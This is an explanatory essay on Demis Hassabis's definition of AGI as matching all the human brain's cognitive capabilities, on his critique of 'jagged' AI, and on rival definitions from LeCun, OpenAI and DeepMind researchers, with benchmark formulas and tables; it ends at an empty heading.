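# Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI and his critique of "jagged" AI

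## What Hassabis means by AGI, and LeCun's objection

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with general, human-level ability, but people disagree about what that requires, and so about how close anyone is to building it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He has argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, do not meet this standard. He calls them jagged, meaning that they do very well at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. He has also argued that they do not yet invent things the way the best human minds have.

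Hassabis studied computer science at Cambridge and programmed AI for games before doing a PhD in cognitive neuroscience on memory and imagination. His work at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, includes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. It also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

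### His wording from 2023 to 2026

Hassabis described general AI in a July 2023 interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. He said it meant a system that could handle many kinds of mental work "out of the box" and that "basically has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have".

His wording in 2024 was looser. In an interview for Acumen's *Mind over matter*, he required only that AGI perform "almost any cognitive task that humans can". That November, he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described AGI as "a system that can perform almost any cognitive task at a human level" in their Fortune essay *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024).

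By July 2025, Hassabis had also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) that a true AGI system would need a world model, meaning an internal model of how physical things behave. This requirement concerns one part of an AGI and doesn't specify how much the whole system must be able to do.

Hassabis stressed the word "all" again in 2026. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a long published conversation, he said that he had always defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He added that any candidate must be consistent across the whole range of human abilities and capable of real leaps of discovery. *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* records the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's interview with him on stage at Davos in January 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that the field had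 more or less passed AGI already and should talk about superintelligence instead. Hassabis flatly rejected this, saying that AGI had a scientific definition and that nobody should turn it into a marketing term. He said it meant "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", up to the creativity of Einstein, Picasso or Mozart. He also included physical intelligence, the bodily control that athletes have and robots lack.

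Two later definitions are shorter. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". In September he launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI, with Manyika and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their launch essay has almost the same definition. The three directors add in the essay that they expect the remaining gaps in AI systems to close soon. The institute does not present its essays as Google's official view.

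Hassabis has said more than once that his definition has not changed. He said "always" in the conversation with Manyika, and he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in an interview that Versolexis reposted, that "we've always been very consistent in how we define AGI". He is mostly right. In every version, the standard is the human mind, the abilities are cognitive, and breadth matters more than brilliance at any one thing. He was already using the "all" of his 2026 definition in 2023, so it would be unfair to accuse him of inventing a stricter test once models could pass the old one.

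The "almost" in the 2024 wording is harder to reconcile with the rest. It may just be loose phrasing for a general readership, but taken literally it changes which systems count as AGI. A system that could do everything an able professional does but could not produce a new theory of physics might well pass as doing "almost any cognitive task at a human level", since very few people have ever produced one. It would clearly fail if "all" includes what Einstein did. "Almost" could therefore exempt the abilities on which Hassabis now rests much of his case.

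Consistency and invention also became explicit only later. The one-line definitions of 2023 and 2024 mention neither. Hassabis was thinking about creativity by early 2025, when he discussed with Big Technology how hard it was to get it out of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind modern chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. He can reply that both demands were always implicit in "all", which is a good reply for invention, because human beings do invent. The case that physical intelligence was included from the start is weaker, because he added it at Davos and the definitions of July and September 2026 again cover only cognitive capabilities.

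### Why the brain is the standard

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something of a certain kind exists, most simply by producing an example. Hassabis applies the term to the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. In their 2026 conversation, Hassabis and Manyika discuss how minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method, telescopes, jets and computers, and how history's artists and philosophers worked with the same kind of brain. Hassabis concludes that nobody can be sure a system is fully general until it can do everything this brain architecture is known to do.

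So the argument is partly about evidence. With only one example of general intelligence, the human mind, nobody can tell which of its abilities are essential and which are incidental, so the cautious course is to require all of them. This is a reasonable policy for someone who wants to be sure, but it is less obviously a definition, because a system could be general and still lack some human ability, just as people lack the echolocation of bats.

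The definition also requires more than any individual has achieved. Einstein, for example, did not compose like Mozart. Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a system able to do everything on his list would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans had come up with new theories, and he reserved "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging in weather satellites. But he also wanted one system with the potential to reach the top in every domain. No person has come near that, so his AGI would have a superhuman range even if it never beat the best human at anything.

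Hassabis also makes a theoretical argument based on Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the symbol under the head and the machine's current state, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and what state comes next. Turing conjectured that, with unlimited time, the device could carry out any calculation that someone can spell out step by step. Ordinary computers are "Turing machines in effect", as Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, though their memory is finite. He regards the brain as an approximate, biological Turing machine and infers that it could in theory learn anything computable.

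That inference has a gap, because Turing's idea concerns carrying out a procedure that the machine already has, while learning means finding the procedure, usually from limited examples. A machine that can run every program has no guarantee of finding the right one. Hassabis recognises part of this difficulty. He accepts the "no free lunch" theorem, a result from the 1990s that, roughly, any learning or search method that does better on some kinds of problem does worse on others. He agrees that any finite system must therefore specialise to some degree, but he cares more about the brain's potential to learn almost anything, especially with the help of the tools that people build.

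### The dispute with LeCun

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping develop deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covered his remarks and Hassabis's reply on X.

LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is not general. People think of themselves as general, he said, but "it's simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which he said humans are bad at because playing well requires searching quickly through a branching tree of possible moves, and the brain lacks the speed and memory to do so. He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as calculus,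 can be easy for computers, while robots still cannot do what any cat can. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun similarly says that evolution gave humans what was useful for their survival, and that a generally intelligent species would not lose at chess to a 30-dollar gadget.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which here means the ability to do well at every possible task. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. By "general" he meant that the architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought this was true of both brains and AI foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. On chess, he found it amazing that humans had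 invented the game at all, along with the rest of civilisation "from science to 747s". He added that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, may not play perfectly but does remarkably well with a brain that evolved for other purposes.

The chess example does not really count against Hassabis's definition, which requires an AGI to match what people can do. If people play chess badly compared with machines, an AGI may too. His point about inventing chess is stronger evidence than it looks, because evolution cannot have selected anyone for aircraft design. His Turing-machine argument, though, proves less than he wanted. He wrote that foundation models are approximate Turing machines too, but he also held that they are not yet AGI. If both claims are true, being an approximate Turing machine cannot be what makes a system generally intelligent.

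Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* summarizes LeCun's reply. He called the disagreement largely semantic, since his objection was to treating "general" and "human-level" as the same thing. He granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning that it could carry out any computation with unlimited time and memory. But he said that it is very inefficient at most computations under real constraints, and that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions (rules that give an output for every input).

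Simple counting supports his claim about the fraction. A system that receives $n$ yes-or-no signals has $2^n$ possible input patterns. If it must answer yes or no, a task in the simplest sense is a choice of answer for each pattern, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible tasks. Three signals give 8 patterns and 256 tasks. Three hundred signals, far fewer than an eye sends, give about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the number of tasks is 2 raised to that power. If $B$ bits are enough to describe any setting of a brain, with every connection and its strength, then the brain has at most $2^B$ settings and can perform at most $2^B$ of the tasks. To cover all the tasks for three hundred signals, $B$ would have to be at least $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than anything made of atoms can store.

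This proves that no brain is universal and that no computer ever will be. Hassabis had never claimed otherwise. Nearly all the tasks in the count are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn, and nobody wants a machine that knows them. His definition requires the abilities that humans have, which cover a tiny fraction of those tasks, and it would not need to change even if LeCun were right about everything else.

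LeCun's remark about efficiency is a stronger objection, and it weakens Hassabis's explanation of why the brain deserves the word "general". Even if a brain could learn something given unlimited time, perhaps no brain ever will, so being "capable of learning anything computable" is a poor guide to what people can do in a lifetime. The remark does not weaken his standard, which rests on what humans have achieved with limited time and memory.

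### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors turned the objection into a proposal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal. In a direct reply to Hassabis, LeCun and his co-authors deny confusing two kinds of intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They say people can neither act well in every computable environment nor adapt to every computable task. They also write that it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately Turing complete, which goes further than LeCun did in December. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

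Goldfeder and colleagues say a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, internally consistent and measurable, and they argue that Hassabis's is inconsistent. They take his wording, that AGI should do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", from a 2024 article in Science by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. They object that a definition limited to humans is not general, and that one limited to cognitive tasks seems to leave out physical ones such as walking. Hassabis had partly answered the point about physical tasks at Davos a month before they raised it. The rest of their objection is to the name. If he called his target "human-range AI", the inconsistency would disappear and the test would be just as hard. They anticipate this reply and argue that the name of a field's goal matters, because a field that takes humans as its model of generality will aim to copy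 humans, which is too narrow. That is a fair argument about what researchers should build, but it doesn't show that Hassabis's standard is the wrong measure of whether a machine has matched the human mind.

Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how quickly a system picks up new skills. The system does not have to master the whole human range at once. They expect specialists to outperform generalists, because a system with finite resources does better at one task when it can concentrate on it. They say an AI that folds proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry, and they cite Hassabis's own AlphaFold as an example of a successful specialist.

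Goldfeder and colleagues admit that their definition of SAI does not specify which tasks are useful. Speed of learning can be measured in principle, but only on a chosen set of tasks, and choosing that set raises much the same problem they find in performance-based definitions. SAI is also a harder goal than Hassabis's AGI in one respect, because a system must be able to surpass people at anything, not just match them.

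The two camps disagree about how to build human-level AI, not just about words. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he doubts that LLMs will get them there. An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and LeCun has argued that its errors compound. If each token has a chance $e$ of going wrong, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but neither has to be true. In a discussion with Manyika, Hassabis describes Deep Think, a Gemini model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as reworking a draft proof until it has one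 that is verifiably correct. He told Kantrowitz that large foundation models would certainly be a key component of AGI, but that it was an open question whether they would be the only one.

Hassabis and LeCun agree more about learning than their exchange suggests. At Davos, Hassabis said that the "general" in AGI meant general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain, and SAI is a proposal to measure that ability. They would disagree about a system that still fails at some tasks. It could qualify for SAI if it learned those tasks fast enough, but Hassabis wants exhaustive testing to show that no such failures remain before anyone calls a system AGI.

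## How OpenAI and DeepMind's researchers define AGI

Hassabis compares an AI with the human mind, while OpenAI has usually compared it with human workers, so they differ on which failures count against it. Researchers at DeepMind, Hassabis's own laboratory, have also proposed definitions, some of which are easier to meet than his.

### OpenAI's economic tests

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs constant supervision would not qualify, and neither would one that only matches people. But the definition allows AGI to be bad at some jobs, and it leaves out anything nobody pays for. The Charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A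 typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for tracking progress. Level one is chatbots, level two is "reasoners", which solve problems as well as a highly educated person, and level three is agents, which act on a user's behalf. Level four is "innovators", which can help with invention, though Hassabis requires more than that for AGI. Level five is systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at level one, close to level two.

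Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, was due to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, they had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Under a new agreement in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. The change meant that OpenAI, which had a financial interest in the answer, no longer made the final decision, though the announcement gave no criteria for the panel to use. OpenAI has since put less weight on AGI in its public principles, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes.

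There is a good case for an economic test of AGI. If people care about AGI mainly because of its effects on jobs, prices and power, it makes sense to define it by something close to those effects, which outsiders can observe. Nobody has a complete list of the brain's cognitive capabilities, but employers already divide work into jobs, set pay for them and notice when someone does them badly. Paid work is also a demanding sample of what people can do, because AI developers did not choose the tasks. A model may do well in an exam because its training data included similar questions, but a paying client would probably notice within a year if it couldn't do the work.

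In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit the Charter with judging systems by what they can do and offering a possible measure, but they also find two weaknesses. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value, although they can contribute to it indirectly, through the sales of a novel or the success of a chief executive. A system also has to be in use before it creates any value, so laws or public opposition could keep a very capable one from ever counting as AGI.

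The economic value of work also changes. Observatories once paid people to do arithmetic all day, but that stopped being valuable human work when machines took it over. If the same happens to bookkeeping and translation, the work that stays valuable will be whatever machines still do badly. A system could then do nearly everything that people were paid for in 2018 and still fall short of "most" economically valuable work. Fixing the list of jobs at some date would solve this, but the Charter doesn't do so. The profit threshold is worse because profit depends on competition. Several companies with equally able systems might undercut one another until none could make $100 billion, and by that test none would have AGI.

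### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Altman also called AGI under-defined in the late 2025 remarks to Kantrowitz that Hassabis dismissed as marketing. In a further reply, Hassabis questioned the plans for advertising in ChatGPT, asking why a company that expected AGI soon would bother with ads. His question proves little, because a company can need revenue now whatever it expects later, and he was running a competitor. His complaint about commercial motives is stronger, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had tied money to the term. But Altman was right that AGI is under-defined, since OpenAI itself had used a comparison with workers, a five-level scale and a profit figure to define it.

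OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Gizmodo reports a more careful version of his claim, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* records that he also conceded AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, so this was a senior executive's opinion and not the formal declaration described in the Microsoft agreement.

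Constantin reported that Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told the Financial Times later that month that it was premature to say AGI had arrived. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Legg accepted that organisations define AGI differently but thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, which he took to mean being able to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

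This is a better reply than appealing to DeepMind's stricter standard, because it answers Brockman using OpenAI's own definition. Astra's launch demonstrations included laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city scene and drafting a tax return. They show that it can do many kinds of work, but drafting one return doesn't show that it outperforms accountants, and the Charter requires a comparison with people across most valuable work. Without that comparison, Brockman and Legg were both giving personal judgements.

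### Levels of AGI

Legg is also one of the eight authors of Levels of AGI, the scheme that Morris and colleagues first published in November 2023. They reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI, and drew six principles from them:

- Judge a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism. An AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
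- Consider both generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do, and performance, meaning how well it does them.
- Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
- Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
- Test it on realistic tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons.
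- Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The resulting grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. Narrow systems are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
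|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
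| 4. Exceptional (first called Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as Emerging AGI.

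"Levels of AGI" also places other people's definitions on its scale. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter matches Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. OpenAI's written definition is therefore demanding, and a company that wanted to declare AGI early would benefit from interpreting it loosely.

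Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks belong in the test or what proportion of them a system must pass. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent and are still generally intelligent. That makes their standard more forgiving than Hassabis's. But they also say that a system is not an AGI at a given level if it cannot adequately perform tasks that people can typically do. The two rules can conflict, because a system might pass 95% of a very large test and still fail tasks that almost any adult can do.

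### A profile instead of a grade

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. In March 2026, a DeepMind team that again included Legg published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

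They propose giving an AI system and a large group of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. For each faculty, researchers then work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on any of them.

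This comparison group is less demanding than the one in Levels of AGI, since beating the median adult at a legal problem is easier than beating the median lawyer. Requiring all ten faculties at once partly offsets this. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 ($2^{10}$) would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Still, a system above the median on all ten would be more evenly capable than a typical person.

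The framework is much less useful for detecting the kind of invention that Hassabis cares about. Burnell and colleagues do not make creativity a separate faculty, because the quality of a new idea is hard to judge objectively, especially when it is unlike anything before it. They instead measure some of its ingredients, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas. The human sample is also unlikely to include anyone capable of such invention. If, for example, one adult in ten million had originated a major scientific theory, a sample of 10,000 adults would have about one chance in a thousand of including such a person. Outscoring everyone in the sample would therefore not show whether a system could do what Einstein did. Burnell and colleagues recognise that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability, and they call for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the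 99th percentile in every faculty.

### Legg's minimal and full AGI

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg distinguished two standards that people often conflate. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder reported that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He still gave the 50% figure in September 2026, after Astra's release.

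Legg's proposed test is strict even for the lower standard. A system would first have to succeed at a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams with full access to the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and it would pass only if they found none. The testers could concentrate on whatever the system does worst, so a high average score would not make up for a failure.

### One system under each definition

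A system that does most paid desk work well, but sometimes gets easy visual questions wrong and has never originated a theory, would count as AGI under some of these definitions but not others.

| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI on a generous reading | Whether "most economically valuable work" means desk work |
| OpenAI's five levels | At least level three, agents | It can carry out work for people |
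| The $100 billion threshold | Unclear | How much profit the market would allow |
| Levels of AGI | Probably Competent AGI | The median skilled adult on "most" tasks |
| The 2026 cognitive framework | Probably a weakness in perception | A separate comparison for each faculty |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | Testers can find a typical human task that it fails |
| Legg's full AGI | No | The same failure, and no exceptional achievements |
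| Hassabis's definition | No | "All" the brain's capabilities, shown consistently |

A system that only does desk jobs might not meet the Charter's definition, because nurses, builders and cooks also do valuable work, and desk jobs might not make up "most" of the total. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it had closed its robotics division in 2021. Even if only desk work counts, the system has to be autonomous and do the work better than people.

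Under Levels of AGI, the visual mistakes matter only if they are common enough to count as failing a task that people can typically do. The rating also depends on the system being able to learn new skills, which its desk work alone does not establish. Small gaps matter more under the cognitive framework. If the median adult answers 98 of 100 easy visual questions correctly and the system answers 90, the system is below the median on those questions. It could still reach the median for perception overall if researchers averaged those questions with other perceptual tasks that it does very well.

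If engineers fixed the visual mistakes and months of searching turned up no others, the system would be a minimal AGI. It would not yet meet the standard for full AGI or Hassabis's definition, because nobody would have seen it invent anything. That wouldn't prove it was unable to, since most people have never originated a theory either. Hassabis's definition depends on what a system is capable of, so a convincing demonstration of invention would change that conclusion.

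Hassabis's standard lies between the top two levels of the 2023 scheme, Exceptional and Superhuman. An Exceptional AGI could match the 99th percentile of physicists and still fail his test, because far fewer than one in a hundred physicists have produced anything like general relativity. But a Superhuman system must outperform every human, which his definition doesn't require.

Hassabis's definition matches Legg's full AGI almost exactly, and the only clear difference is the physical intelligence that Hassabis added at Davos. Legg also endorsed this stricter meaning of AGI in the DeepMind Institute's launch essay. The institute's three directors say that AI still lacks consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026). However, Legg calls a less capable system "minimal AGI", and his 2028 estimate is for that. If such a system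 arrives by then, Legg could say that a form of AGI exists and Hassabis could say that it does not, even if they agree on what the system can do.

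## Must AGI be consistent? The critique of jagged AI

Under Hassabis's definition, a few wrong answers to easy questions can disqualify a system from counting as AGI, however good its other work is. He thinks such mistakes are evidence about the whole system, because people who can do the hard things in a subject can nearly always do the easy ones.

### Where the word comes from

Hassabis did not coin "jagged". In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged frontier" between the tasks AI can and can't do. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) credits them with the idea. According to that paper, the 2023 study looked at the productivity of knowledge workers and found that how hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026)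 also cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote about the same unevenness in 2024.

People noticed that AI systems had uneven abilities before the term "jagged" was used for this. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

### From "not consistent" to "jagged"

In January 2025 Hassabis told Big Technology that AI systems were very strong in some areas but "surprisingly weak and flawed" in others. He wanted an AGI to behave robustly across all cognitive tasks. In July, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called this unevenness "jagged intelligence".

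In August he gave a sharper example. Deep Think, the Gemini model that had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad, could still make mistakes in high-school maths or fail at simple games. According to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said "it shouldn't be that easy for the average person" to find a trivial flaw. He also complained that models were close to the maximum score on many standard tests. Gemini models had scored 99.2% on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, which left little room to measure improvement and did not reveal their weaknesses elsewhere. He wanted harder tests, and broader ones that covered areas such as intuitive physics.

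In the same month, Altman introduced GPT-5 as "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". Tangermann reports in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* that Hassabis called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense at a summit in September. Hassabis said the models had some PhD-level capabilities but still made simple mistakes in school maths and counting if someone phrased the question a certain way. This is a strong reply to Altman, because an expert in anything should be able to count. Tangermann correctly adds that Google's Gemini had similar problems, but Hassabis had said much the same about Gemini a month before.

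He repeated the olympiad example in Delhi in February 2026 and called consistency "probably one of the biggest issues". NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis* lists consistency as one of three gaps he named, alongside continual learning and long-term planning. The Tribune (2026) quotes him as saying that today's systems are very good at certain things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same things".

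That last phrase combines two distinct complaints. A system can be uneven, excellent at algebra but hopeless at reading maps. It can also be unreliable, getting a sum right today but wrong tomorrow when somebody rewords it. "Jagged" fits the first problem better and "consistency" the second, but Hassabis uses both words for both.

### Does an easy mistake show that general ability is missing?

Hassabis seems to argue that people who win olympiad medals can do school maths because they learned it on the way and still use it. Someone who sees a person solve a hard problem can therefore assume they can solve easy ones too, and exams for people depend on this assumption. It doesn't hold for an AI that solves the hard problem but fails the easy one. On this argument, the AI's successes don't come from an expert's broad competence, so a medal is weak evidence of what else it can do.

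The point about evidence seems right and is a good reason not to treat a high score on a hard test as a sign of general ability. The further claim that general ability is missing needs more support.

Even experts make elementary mistakes. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, reportedly offered 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19. Nobody concluded that he couldn't do arithmetic, because he would have seen the mistake as soon as anyone pointed it out. Hassabis can reply that he means something worse than a slip, since a mathematician who could do a sum in one wording but regularly failed it in another would be very odd.

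But even a regular failure may have a narrow cause. A language model receives text as tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters in a word. People have comparable weak spots. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. This is a flaw in human vision, but it is very weak evidence about human reasoning. An AI's mistakes on easy questions might be similar, and finding out requires checking how many there are and which kinds of question produce them.

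### A task battery and a hunt for flaws

Hassabis suggested two checks on the Lex Fridman Podcast. One is brute force: test the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people are known to manage. The other is to give a few hundred of the world's top experts, "the Terence Taos of each subject area", a month or two with the system. If they couldn't find an obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident that it was fully general. (Tao is among the most admired living mathematicians.)

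The two checks make up for each other's weaknesses. If a system completed 30,000 randomly chosen tasks without a mistake, a statistician could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about one in 10,000 tasks of that sort. But a test battery contains only what its designers thought to include, and the failures Hassabis has in mind often depend on odd wording. Experts who can follow up a suspicion are more likely to find those failures.

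A steady supply of embarrassing screenshots is also poor evidence of a high error rate, because a system with many users can fail often in total even if it rarely fails any one of them. If a system failed one easy question in 10,000, most users would rarely notice, but a million users asking ten such questions a day would see about a thousand failures daily, and the funniest would spread online.

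Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's achievements for granted and focus on its mistakes. He added that people have obvious limits too, and wondered whether one astonishing feat might be better evidence of AGI. Hassabis wanted both such a feat and broad testing. He did not really answer the point about human limits, though his battery of tests partly addresses it by including only tasks people can do. The experts' search for flaws would need the same restriction, because otherwise they could fail any person within minutes using a simple two-line optical illusion.

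### Measuring unevenness

No one appears to have run either check at the scale he described, but several groups have measured parts of the problem. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, based on a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and uses tests adapted from ones designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both had what the paper calls a jagged profile, strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories.

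Those scores are out of date, since OpenAI has replaced both models. The method's total score can also hide inconsistency. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90%.

The 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues, whose lead author also led the work on Levels of AGI, proposes measuring the unevenness itself. For each task $i$, researchers compare the model's score $x_i$ with the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

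$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A result of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Researchers then cap extreme values, for example at 3 and −3, so that one wildly superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the capped values across all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

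Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models, using the AIME for maths and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Maths | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is smoother because it improved much more at the puzzles, where the older one had been below the human average. The comparison covers only two tasks, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence about Gemini as a whole.

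Hassabis's definition sets a minimum level of ability across all tasks, so it doesn't require smoothness in the sense this index measures. In the example, Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tasks but still has an index of 0.91, while a system that was equally terrible at everything would score a perfect 0. A system that met Hassabis's minimum everywhere would qualify as AGI even if it were far better than people at mathematics and only just matched them at reading maps. Morris and colleagues likewise treat AGI as a minimum level of general ability, with some abilities well above it.

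### Humanity's First Exam

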